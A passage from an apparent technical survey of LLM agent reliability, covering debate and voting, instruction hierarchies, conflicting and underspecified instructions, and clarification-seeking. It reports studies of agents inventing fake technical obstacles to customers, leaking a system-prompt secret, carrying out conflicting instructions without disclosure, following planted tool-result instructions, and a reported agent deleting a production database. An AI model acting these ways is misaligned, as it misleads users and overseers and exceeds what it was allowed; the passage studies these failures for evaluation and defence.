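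Even if the calls' errors were fully independent, the system as described would miss its target. It adds calls when the vote is split 3–2 but accepts a result when at least four of the first five calls agree. At an error rate of 5%, at least four of five calls are wrong about 30 times per million actions. If they give the same wrong answer, which the calculation assumes, the system accepts it without adding calls.

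The reported votes don't fit the assumption either. Independent errors at a rate of 5% would produce a 3–2 split in about 2.3% of actions, but Patel and colleagues report contested votes in about 11%. Some actions were probably much harder than others, and the calls would tend to fail together on those.

Voters also share any mistakes in their instructions. If the model that splits up the task misreads "cancel my order" as referring to Thursday's order, all 13 calls receive the wrong order number and can agree on a correctly executed cancellation of the wrong order. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting can't correct an error that all the models share. The guarantee therefore does not hold, although redundancy can still remove many random errors.

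### Debate with an equal budget

In a typical debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own for a few rounds. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. Debate uses many more model calls than a single answer, so a fair test gives both methods the same number of calls.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debate with independent sampling at the same budget, using 23 small models. Three agents debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples from one model. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three of the four tasks. It had no advantage over the nine-sample vote, which won by 2.3 points on a test of common sense. Debate did correct errors, though. Teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models.

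Reading other answers can make a model less accurate. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate among copies of one model with revision in isolation. On a set of hard knowledge questions, isolated revision was 2.7 to 6.0 points more accurate than debate for all three models tested and used less than half as many tokens. On hard arithmetic problems, Ministral scored 48.3% with isolated revision and 20.7% with debate. This may be because a model switches from a correct answer to a wrong one when the others agree on the wrong one.

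Other comparisons are less negative. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate was slightly better than voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. *RedDebate* (2025) found a clearer benefit for safety, with three rounds of debate producing fewer unsafe responses than one model that criticised and revised its own work with an equal token budget. That comparison did not include a vote over independent samples, and avoiding an unsafe response is a different task from finding a factual error.

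A more structured procedure gives the models separate roles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* tested such a procedure on 300 claims with fixed evidence. Two models proposed findings for and against each claim, code checked their quotations, and an auditor judged each finding without seeing which side it was meant to support. Code then derived a verdict or abstained.

| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
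|---|---|
| One judge with 9 billion parameters | 186 |
| One judge with 27 billion parameters | 156 |
| Vote of five by the smaller judge | 196 |
| Smaller judge, overruled when the role procedure reached a verdict | 195 |
| Role procedure alone | 153 to 164 |

The vote and the combined procedure cost about the same and produced almost the same gain. The role procedure did badly alone because it abstained on almost half of the claims. The verdicts it did give were correct 77% to 81% of the time, and using an auditor from another model family did not make them more accurate or more independent of the judge.

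## Detecting contradictory instructions

Judges and panels compare an agent's action with its instructions, but they can't reach a clear verdict when the instructions contradict each other. A detector therefore has to compare the instructions with one another, and the user needs to know how the agent dealt with the contradiction.

### Where instructions come from

*Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) lists five sources of instructions: the operator (the company that deploys the agent), a configuration file in the code repository, the user, tool results, and notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. Outsiders sometimes plant instructions in tool results, but many conflicts involve no attacker. A note may be out of date, or two teams may have written rules without reading each other's.

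In one test, a model must write a response with named data fields, but five sources specify different naming styles: camelCase from the operator, PascalCase in the configuration file, kebab-case from the user, SCREAMING_SNAKE_CASE in the tool result and snake_case in the saved note. Qwen3-8B followed the tool result. Its output was valid, and nothing in it showed that the model had ignored the other four instructions.

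To handle a conflict well, an agent has to get four steps right:

1. Notice that the instructions conflict.
2. Decide which instruction has authority.
3. Act on that decision.
4. Tell the user about the conflict and what it did.

A model can fail at the third step even after getting the first two right. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a system prompt that contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. When the user asked for pseudocode describing the system prompt, the model noted in its reasoning that the reply must not contain the access code, then included it in the pseudocode.

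### Noticing a conflict

*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked models whether requests contained conflicting constraints. The researchers took 100 writing and question-answering requests, added constraints on matters such as length, wording and format, and then added others that contradicted the existing ones. For example, one request called for an email of exactly five sentences and also at least ten. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average F1 at detecting conflicts, at 91.5%, followed by Claude 4.5 Sonnet at 87.3%.

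About half of the requests in each test set contained a conflict, so a model that flagged every request would score about 67%. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only slightly higher, at 72.1%. The published scores imply that, of the two best models, Claude found about 99% of the conflicts but also flagged 26 of the 100 sound requests, while DeepSeek-R1 found about 92% and flagged 8.

Conflicts between different kinds of constraint were usually harder to find. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.7% when both constraints were of the same kind, such as two length limits, but 74.6% when they were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style.

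An agent's instructions may also conflict only in certain situations. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, a system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asks when the next model will come out. The email is just information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but if the user wants the agent to answer it, the sender's question becomes a request that conflicts with the system prompt. An engineer can check the standing instructions against each other once, before deployment, but the harness has to check for conflicts again as the context changes.

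A separate check can work much better than expecting the model to notice a conflict during its main task. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it to rewrite a reply in French. It kept to English 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came in between, but never when there were eight. When a separate prompt asked whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier, higher-priority instruction, the model's accuracy stayed near perfect. Every case in that test contained a conflict, so it did not measure false alarms, although the researchers found elsewhere that such checks did little harm on compatible requests.

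### The instruction hierarchy

The usual way to decide which instruction has authority is the instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. It ranks instructions by their source, and higher-ranked instructions override lower-ranked ones that conflict with them. Kariyappa and Suh use the order system prompt, user, conversation history, tool results. If I is the set of all instructions in the context, the agent should follow the active set

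A = I \ {i ∈ I : some j ∈ I has a higher rank than i and conflicts with i}

Suppose the system prompt requires English, and the user asks for French and a short answer. The active set excludes the request for French because it conflicts with the higher-ranked system prompt. The other two instructions remain, so the agent should write a short answer in English.

Now suppose the user asks for exactly five sentences and also for at least ten. Neither instruction outranks the other, so both stay in A, and no answer can satisfy A. The hierarchy only settles conflicts between instructions of different ranks. The same problem arises when the operator's policy and the repository's configuration file conflict and are both in the system prompt, unless there is a rule for choosing between them.

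### How well models follow the hierarchy

*IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts that the hierarchy does settle. In some, the user asked for something the system prompt forbade. In others, a tool result contained an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often models followed the higher-ranked instruction.

| What the higher-ranked rule protects | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
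|---|---|---|
| Language, wording and format | 84.5% | 49.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Private information | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Which tools the agent may use | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| The arguments of tool calls | 91.5% | 76.7% |
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8% | Not tested |
| The user's task | Not tested | 66.6% |
| Average | 84.6% | 69.6% |

The models succeeded more than 96% of the time on similar tasks without a conflict, so most of the failures come from the conflict itself. Models that score well against users don't always score well against tool results. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool results, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% and 100%. Clearer rules also helped. Average compliance in a matched set of cases rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule.

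These scores measure which instruction the model obeyed, not why it failed. Kariyappa and Suh looked for the cause in models' written reasoning, which is useful evidence but may not fully reflect how a model reached its answer. When the conflicting messages were next to each other, Qwen3.6-35B usually identified both instructions and followed the wrong one. As more conversation separated them, it missed the system prompt's instruction more often. A reminder of which message takes priority would help with the first problem, and repeating the system prompt's instruction would help with the second.

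*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) used the same three stages and found that, for eight of nine models, the most common failure was to state the right choice and then give a wrong answer. But it analysed only answers that matched neither of the two requested results. This excludes answers where the model carried out the lower-ranked task correctly and includes those where it chose the right task but did it badly. The finding therefore gives little evidence of how often models pick the wrong instruction.

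### Position, role and label

A system prompt differs from a user's message in several ways. It comes first, the chat format marks it as a system message, and its text may name the operator as its source. Laddha and colleagues built the WhoWins benchmark to separate the effects of position, role and label. It keeps the wording of each instruction fixed and changes only how it reaches the model. They tested 14 open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters, most of them with reasoning both on and off, and a program scored 1,887,356 replies. Unless noted otherwise, the percentages below cover only decided replies, meaning those that followed one of the competing instructions.

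Position had a large effect on which instruction LLMs followed. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, LLMs followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the model, but only 23% to 63% of the time when the lines were in separate messages.

The effect of the system role depended on the model family. The table's middle column covers conflicts among the user, tool results and saved notes. The last column covers conflicts between an operator's instruction in the system message and a later instruction from one of those sources. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, the operator's instruction was in the developer message, which serves a similar purpose.

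| Model family | Later instruction wins | Operator's instruction wins |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69% to 89% | 6% to 17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% to 81% | 12% to 42% |
| gpt-oss | 51% to 58% | 63% to 76% |

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages, which probably explains part of the difference. The Qwen models mostly followed the later instruction, even when the earlier one came from the operator.

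Laddha and colleagues separated the effect of a message's role from that of its label by moving the operator's instruction into an ordinary user message, where it still came first and was still labelled as operator policy. The move made every model more likely to follow the instruction in tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, by 6 to 49 percentage points, possibly because chat formats also put tool descriptions in the system or developer message, so the move separated the instruction from them. The effect did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no such tools. In those tasks, gpt-oss followed the instruction more often in its original role.

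Numbering the instructions by priority helped but was not fully reliable. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-27B followed the higher-priority instruction in 98.5% of the replies that followed one of the two, but in only 87.1% of all usable replies, because some followed neither.

The evidence on instruction order is also inconsistent. A study by He and colleagues found that when two constraints conflict within one prompt, models tend to follow the later one, whereas WhoWins found the opposite within one message. The study by He and colleagues used longer prompts and different models, but neither study shows which difference matters. An engineer therefore can't rely on a general rule about where to put an important instruction, and should test the placement on the model in use.

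### Saved memory against skill files

Some agents also load skill files, in which developers describe how to carry out a type of task. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) studies what happens when a skill file contradicts the user's saved memory. Harnesses typically insert both into the same part of the prompt, and no standard ranks one above the other. A fixed ranking would also cause problems, because an agent that always follows skill files ignores users' legitimate exceptions, while one that always follows memory can let an old habit override a security update.

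Pandey ran three open-weight models on 52 such conflicts. The models followed the skill file in 28% to 97% of decided runs, depending on the model and the type of conflict. They differed most when the skill file required an action that the user had forbidden, such as migrating a database without approval. Llama 3.3 70B followed the skill file in 97% of these runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%.

Pandey then added a sentence to the prompt saying that skill files take absolute precedence. The two larger models mostly complied but still broke the rule in up to 17% of runs, depending on the type of conflict. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, still followed memory over the skill file in most conflicts over facts and procedures.

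The rule also raised the share of runs in which GPT-OSS-20B carried out forbidden actions from 28% to 90%, although the rule did not mention safety or permissions. A company might add such a rule to settle disagreements over server addresses and unintentionally cancel its users' prohibitions. Pandey argues that the more restrictive instruction is the safer default for irreversible actions, since an agent that waits can still act later. A ranking could include an exception for these actions, but the study did not test such a ranking.

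### Noticing a conflict without reporting it

Models often fail to mention conflicts that they can detect. He et al. gave six models requests with one or two conflicts and asked only for the result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it raised the problem in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36%, and in 9% it resolved the conflict itself and said so. GPT-4o answered without mentioning the conflict 97.5% of the time.

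They then tried a guiding prompt that told four older models to look for conflicts and ask for clarification if they found any. The first two columns of numbers cover requests with one conflict.

| Model | Silent about the conflict, no guiding prompt | Silent about the conflict, guiding prompt | Needless questions about sound requests, guiding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 4% | 40% |
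| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 4% | 53% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 18% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 93% | 16% | 22% |

The prompt made the models report most conflicts, but also report conflicts that weren't there. If 5% of requests contained a conflict, then in every 1,000 requests, GPT-4o with this prompt would ask about 48 of the 50 with a conflict and 380 of the 950 without one. Newer models may do better, but an engineer should measure false detections before using such a prompt.

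The same gap appears when broad roles conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized models two opposing roles of equal standing, such as a cost-conscious buyer and a commission-driven seller. When asked whether the roles were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of replies. When given an ordinary task, they left the conflict unmentioned in half of their replies, and they refused or asked which role to take in only 2%. The 96% may overstate how well the models detect conflicts, because the question hinted at a conflict and the test included no compatible roles.

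Among replies that seemed to combine the buyer's and seller's interests, 62% favoured the buyer. A judge that checks only whether a reply takes both instructions into account would miss this bias.

In WhoWins, at most 2.92% of decided replies to pairs of conflicting instructions flagged the conflict or hedged, whichever model wrote them. This looks far worse than Claude's 45% in ConInstruct, but the two rates are not directly comparable:

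- The WhoWins rate covers only replies that followed one of the instructions, so it leaves out an agent that just stops and asks. In ConInstruct, such replies account for 36 of Claude's 45 percentage points.
- WhoWins found mentions of a conflict by searching for fixed patterns of keywords, which can miss unusual wording. ConInstruct used GPT-4o to classify replies, and its labels matched human ones in 98% of 400 cases.
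- The 45% comes from the best of six models, all different from the 14 in WhoWins.
- ConInstruct asked for written answers, which leave room for an explanation. Many WhoWins tasks asked for a tool call or a file.

Both studies still found that most models usually carry out conflicting requests without comment.

Agents that act through tools may be especially unlikely to disclose conflicts between instructions. In Pandey's tests, 89% of runs disclosed nothing about the conflict. When the agent settled the conflict with a tool call, it wrote no text alongside the call in 98.8% of cases. These figures may overstate how often agents fail to disclose conflicts, because the classification relied partly on keywords and a deployed agent usually gets another turn after a tool call. It could explain itself then, but only after it had acted, for example by migrating a database.

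### Rules that leave no honest reply

An agent may also face rules that together forbid every honest answer. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* tested this with GPT-4o in the role of a bank employee. The agent had to help customers with their bills, but the harness blocked its access to billing records. A second model played an increasingly frustrated customer. The researchers gradually removed the agent's honest options, for example by forbidding it to break character or blame bank policy.

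When the agent could step out of its role or send the customer to another department, it did so and invented nothing. After the researchers removed enough of these options, it began to make up technical obstacles. In one session, it blamed a slow "hand-off" between the customer record system and a billing module, although its prompt mentioned no billing module. It made up obstacles in 6 of 8 sessions, each 60 turns long.

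The prompts probably encouraged this, since some permitted "plausible explanations" or hinted at such excuses. However, the agent invented nothing in 360 turns at the four lowest levels of pressure, where it still had honest exits, even though two of those levels included such encouragement. The lack of an honest exit therefore seems to matter too. The study tested only one model, now dated, so it doesn't show how often current agents do this.

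Supplying the missing facts did not always help. The agent used the correct balance when the researchers provided it before the agent had invented anything, but after three turns with invented obstacles, it ignored the figure and kept blaming the system. Each result comes from a single trial, but together they suggest that a harness should catch the conflict early.

The researchers propose checking, before the agent replies, whether it can satisfy all its active rules at once, and handing the case to a person if it can't. Nobody has tested this yet. A simpler precaution is to make sure the rules always permit at least one honest reply, such as "I can't access your billing records, so I'm passing this to a colleague."

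### Checking the finished reply

An agent may break a rule even after it has recognised the conflict, so it is worth checking the reply as well as the instructions. Kariyappa and Suh tested both kinds of check, using the same model as the agent:

- The input check looks for a conflict while the model is already drafting its answer. If it finds one, the harness discards the draft and starts again with a warning. This added 17% to the median response time on requests without a conflict.
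- The output check reviews the finished draft against the higher-ranked instructions, and the model rewrites the draft if it breaks one. This added 48%.

The output check reduced violations of rules such as those on wording and length by 81% to 99%, depending on the model. Both checks were less effective when another model kept rephrasing its requests to get around the rules. When this succeeded despite the input check, the check had usually detected the conflict, but the model broke the rule anyway.

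Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, propose a detector called ELCD that reads the model's hidden states instead of asking it a question. Like the probes described earlier, it is a small trained classifier. It works in four steps:

1. Wait until the model has finished its reply, then record the last layer's hidden states for the reply's tokens.
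2. Join the hidden state of the final token to the average over the whole reply. The first reflects how the reply ended, and the second reflects its overall content.
3. Feed the result into a small network that returns two numbers, f₁ and f₂, and compute the energy E = −ln(exp f₁ + exp f₂).
4. Flag the reply if E is above a threshold.

Training compares pairs of replies, one that obeys the system prompt and one that breaks it. The loss is max(0, 1 + E_obey − E_break), which is zero only if the energy of the reply that breaks the prompt is at least 1 higher. For example, if E_obey is −4 and E_break is −3.5, the loss is 0.5, and training pushes the energies further apart.

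Ma and colleagues tested ELCD on five open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With the threshold set to catch 95% of violations, ELCD wrongly flagged 3% to 35% of sound replies for kinds of conflict it had seen in training, and 10% to 45% for new kinds. The five methods they compared it with usually flagged far more of the sound replies, often over 90%.

These results may not carry over to real agents. The training examples without a conflict had an empty user message, so the detector could partly have learned to recognise whether a second instruction was present. The study also used a program to label the replies, checking rules such as "no digits" or "exactly 10 sentences". An engineer could run that program instead of ELCD. ELCD would be more useful for rules that no program can check, such as a ban on giving medical advice, but the study did not test any. It also detects only violations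 of the system prompt, so it can't settle a conflict between instructions of equal priority.

### From detection to a good reply

In one of Pandey's scenarios, a user tells an agent to deploy an application. A saved note lists api.legacy.com as the user's deployment target, while the team's skill file allows deployment only to api.v2.com.

The agent needs one address for the deployment tool but has two candidates, so the harness can detect the conflict before the call runs. It can prompt a model to list every instruction that affects the address, with its source, and check whether one address can satisfy them all.

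The agent can then check whether anything settles the conflict. The user's request names no address, and the operator hasn't said whether notes or skill files take priority. If the agent finds that the old server has shut down, the note is out of date, and the agent can deploy to the new address and tell the user why. But if the old server still works and the user saved the note last week, the user may have a good reason for the exception, and the agent can't tell whether the exception still applies.

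Both instructions allow the agent to build and test the application, so it can do that and hold off on deploying. It could then write: "The application is built and all tests pass, but I haven't deployed it yet. Your saved note has api.legacy.com, and the team's deployment guide has api.v2.com. Which should I use?" The user can answer in one word and see which document needs correcting.

Reporting "Deployment complete" would hide the agent's choice, and reporting "The deployment server is not responding" would be inventing an excuse. If the operator had ranked skill files above notes, the agent could deploy to api.v2.com without asking, but it should still mention that this differs from the user's note.

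The harness has to let the agent report the conflict. If it accepts only a tool call with an address, the agent must pick one. An extra tool could pause the deployment and show both instructions to the user. Whether to interrupt the user depends on how much harm deploying to the wrong server would do. Once the user has answered, someone should correct the note or the skill file, or the same conflict will come up at the next deployment.

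## Detecting ambiguous and incomplete requests

Unlike contradictory instructions, a detail missing from a request does not appear in the context, so a detector has to work out what the task requires and check whether the user has supplied it.

### Kinds of gap

An underspecified request can be ambiguous or incomplete. "Send the report to the team" is ambiguous in a company with three teams because it has several reasonable readings, while "send the report" is incomplete because it names no recipient.

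*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also sorts gaps by whether they affect the task's goal, context or constraints. The goal is the result the user wants, the context is the information needed to produce it, such as which file to use, and the constraints limit what the agent may do while producing it. Each of these three parts can be ambiguous or missing, so every task in the benchmark has one complete version and six degraded ones.

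The table shows this for one task, counting the lines in a file. The first three rows shorten the benchmark's wording, and the other four apply its definitions to the same task.

| Version | Request |
|---|---|
| Complete | Count the lines in `in/input.txt` and submit the number. Don't use tools that expose credentials. |
| Ambiguous goal | Pick a suitable summary of `in/input.txt`. Don't use tools that expose credentials. |
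| Missing goal | The input file is `in/input.txt`. Don't use tools that expose credentials. |
| Ambiguous context | Count the lines in the latest input file and submit the number. Don't use tools that expose credentials. |
| Missing context | Count the lines and submit the number. Don't use tools that expose credentials. |
| Ambiguous constraint | Count the lines in `in/input.txt` and submit the number. Don't open anything clearly secret. |
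| Missing constraint | Count the lines in `in/input.txt` and submit the number. |

Real users leave similar gaps. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three junior researchers who used a deep research agent, which searches many sources and writes a cited report. Of the 203 rewrites the researchers made after seeing an answer, 176 added information to the question. Among the original versions of those 176 questions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% a precise term, and 33% a preference about the answer.

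### Gaps that exploration can close

An agent can fill in missing details itself if it can look them up. If a request doesn't specify an input file and the folder contains only one, the agent can identify the file by listing the folder. If the folder contains two, the agent may have to ask the user. It can't look up a budget or permission that the user never wrote down.

Exploring the task environment can also reveal gaps in a request. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 software and database tasks. An agent could neither look up nor guess the missing information. In one task, the user asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. An agent might expect the database notes to define the term, and it has to read them to find out that they don't. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of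 the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore, but only 11% when it had the text of the request alone. A check that runs before the agent starts work would therefore miss most of these gaps.

However, finding relevant material can make a gap in a request harder to notice. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked ten models whether questions were ambiguous, with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The passages helped the models recognise clear questions but not ambiguous ones, and some models got worse at spotting ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages make a question look answerable.

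Wen and colleagues found a similar problem when they removed details from questions for three research agents. The agents searched more widely and retrieved more new documents, but their reports met the original need less well. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The cited sources supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a grounding checker would not catch the problem. For example, if a question about home delivery of HIV drugs loses the words "during the COVID-19 pandemic", an accurate, well-sourced report can still cover the wrong years.

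### How each gap affects a run

Huang and colleagues ran five models in each of four harnesses on all seven versions of 48 tasks, three times each, for 20,160 runs in total. A program checked whether the agent completed the work and whether it followed the constraints in the complete version, including any omitted from the version it received. The last column estimates the share of runs in which the agent would have done both if the user had answered its questions.

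| Version | Completed | Complied | Did both | Asked for clarification | Did both, if answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
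| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

Goal gaps lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points on average. Context gaps lowered it by 51.3 points and used the most tokens, possibly because agents compared several candidate sources. Constraint gaps lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0 points. The work looks finished but breaks a limit the user left unclear or never stated. When the constraint was missing, every run that completed the task violated the constraint.

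That last result partly reflects how the researchers wrote the tasks. In one example, the agent must find meeting times. The complete request forbids it to open protected profiles, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data. The missing-constraint version removes the ban and the warnings, and adds an instruction to use any validation material "that appears useful". An agent that follows this instruction can easily break the hidden ban. Agents might break a ban less often if the user had only forgotten to mention it.

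Requests for clarification received no reply, so the completion figures usually counted a run that stopped to ask as incomplete, even when asking was the right choice. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the gains from asking by replacing the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. This estimate assumes that the user would supply all the missing information and that the agent would then do as well as if it had known from the start. It also ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked.

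On these assumptions, answering the agents' questions would nearly triple the success rate for missing goals, from 12.5% to 36.6%. It would help little with missing constraints, because agents have little reason to ask about a limit they don't know exists, and they asked in only 4.9% of those runs.

The harness also affects how often an agent asks questions. Across the degraded versions, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in OpenClaw. Some of NullClaw's extra questions were probably needless, since agents using it also asked more often on complete tasks, 6.3 points above the average of the other three harnesses.

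### Sorting gaps by repeated runs

Not every missing detail matters. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, remove details from complete requests and measure the effect:

1. A model splits the request into pieces of information. It rates how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it.
2. The system deletes one or more pieces, or replaces them with vague wording such as "the file".
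3. An agent attempts the altered task several times, and the system compares the final states.

| Result of the repeated runs | Type of gap |
|---|---|
| Every run fails | Outcome-critical |
| Some runs succeed, but the final states differ | Divergent |
| Every run reaches the same successful state | Benign |
| Every run reaches the same other state, which satisfies the altered request | None: the change created a new task |

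Changing "find all users aged 18 to 34" to "find all users" creates a new task, because the shorter request is complete but has a different goal. Of 233 altered office tasks, 18 were new tasks and the rest had gaps, of which 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign.

The benign group includes details that the agent can infer or look up, so the method directly tests whether an agent can fill a gap without help. But agents sometimes fail on fully specified tasks too, and their results vary between runs. If an agent solves a task in 30% of attempts, three runs will all fail about a third of the time, which would make a harmless gap look critical. The method also requires a known correct result, so an engineer can use it to build tests but not to check live requests.

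### Wrong targets and excessive scope

In 2026, a coding agent reportedly deleted the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS while working on a task in a test environment. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* as an example of a limit that the instruction did not enforce. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, measures how often agents act on the wrong object or do more than the user intended.

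The benchmark has 69 software operations tasks, such as deleting old code branches or rolling back a release. Each task has 32 wordings, which vary how clearly the user states the action, how clearly they identify the target, and how far a mistake could spread. The environment and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour come from the wording. A program compares the system's state before and after each run.

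In the tests, five combinations of model and harness ran without human approval of individual actions. When agents acted, they acted on a wrong target or went too far in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. The share of all runs was lower, at 27% to 46%, because agents often didn't act.

An unclear target caused the most errors. Among runs where the agent acted, 9.6% hit a wrong target when the request named the exact one, compared with 75.1% when the target was least clear. The share that went too far rose from 31.4% to 87.0%. Vague wording about the action had a weaker effect, and the potential damage made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and in 64.0% when it could affect shared or production systems.

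Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became less clear, but not consistently more often when the action was vague or the stakes were high. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target leads to an obvious question, such as which branch to delete, while a vague action gives the agent nothing specific to ask about. The models were small or are now dated, and many of the systems were simulated, so current agents may have different error rates.

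### Gaps found and needless questions

Trinh and colleagues report both the gaps that agents found and the needless questions they asked. The table shows the share of planted gaps that each agent asked about and the share of its questions that were about a planted gap.

| Model | Gaps found, database | Relevant questions, database | Gaps found, software | Relevant questions, software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
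| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

No model found more than 37% of the gaps in software tasks, and usually about half or more of the questions the models asked were irrelevant. Some of these may have been sensible questions about gaps the researchers had not planted. Every task had gaps, so the test doesn't measure how often an agent would question a complete request.

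Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On 100 tool-use tasks altered to leave out a detail, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and asking raised the success rate of both by 32 percentage points. In 20 of the tasks the omission was benign, because agents had solved them without the missing detail. GPT-5.2 must still have asked in at least 85% of the runs on those 20 tasks.

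As with contradictory instructions, models may recognise a problem without mentioning it. When Su and Cardie asked models to judge whether questions were ambiguous, most identified roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones but also labelled many clear ones as ambiguous. GPT-4 recognised about 90% of the clear questions but only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones. When given the questions to answer, the models asked for clarification in at most about 5% of their replies to ambiguous ones. These models are old, and the test used single questions instead of agent tasks.

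### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

A single confidence score combines doubt about what the user wants with doubt about whether the agent's next action will work. If a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", an agent may be 90% confident that its next action will cancel an order, even though the request doesn't specify which one. If the customer gives the order number but the website is confusing, the agent is uncertain only about how to cancel the order. Asking the customer helps only in the first case.

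*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* prompts the agent for two ratings at every step. The agent first rates its uncertainty about the request, where 0 means the request is fully specified, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. It then chooses an action and rates its confidence in that action. If its uncertainty about the request is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

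The study tested this on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked a detail such as a colour or the object to move. The table shows how often each agent asked for clarification. The figures for complete requests were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

| Model | Shopping, incomplete | Shopping, complete | Household, incomplete | Household, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
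| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% | 61% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 58% | 93% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 51% | 51% | 74% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 84% | 73% | 30% |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% | 48% | 3% |

On the household tasks, every model asked questions more often when the request was missing information. GPT-5.1 found about half of the gaps and asked almost no needless questions. On the shopping tasks, only GLM-4.7 distinguished incomplete requests from complete ones well, and two models asked more often about the complete ones.

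The study compared this method with agents that reported only their confidence in the action. Separating the two kinds of doubt raised average F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on household tasks and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping tasks, but an agent that always asks for clarification would score 0.67. Average accuracy rose less, from 58% to 68% on household tasks and from 32% to 49% on shopping tasks, where guessing would score about 50%.

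The gain may not come from the separation. The new prompt also told agents to look carefully for open details and required them to ask for clarification above the threshold, while the other agents got only general advice to do so. A fairer test would give both groups the same instructions. The longer prompt may also distract agents from the task, since average success across all the study's benchmarks fell from 28.6% to 27.0%.

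The best threshold depends on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks increased DeepSeek's accuracy from 64% to 87% but cut the share of gaps GPT-5.1 found from 48% to 4%. An engineer therefore has to set the threshold for each model using requests with known gaps.

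## Inferring intent and deciding whether to ask

When an agent finds a gap in a request, it can guess or ask the user. A guess may be wrong, but asking takes the user's time, and some gaps don't affect the result. To choose well, the agent needs to estimate what the user wants and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### Weighing the possible intents

Researchers often represent an agent's knowledge of what the user wants as a belief, a list of possible intents with a probability for each. Take the customer with open orders from Tuesday and Thursday who writes "cancel my order". If nothing favours either order, each gets 50%. The customer then adds "I just noticed I chose the wrong size", which fits the newer order better. Say that 35% of people who mean the newer order would write this, but only 15% of people who mean the older one. Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each intent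 θ by the chance of the message under that intent:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(message | θ)

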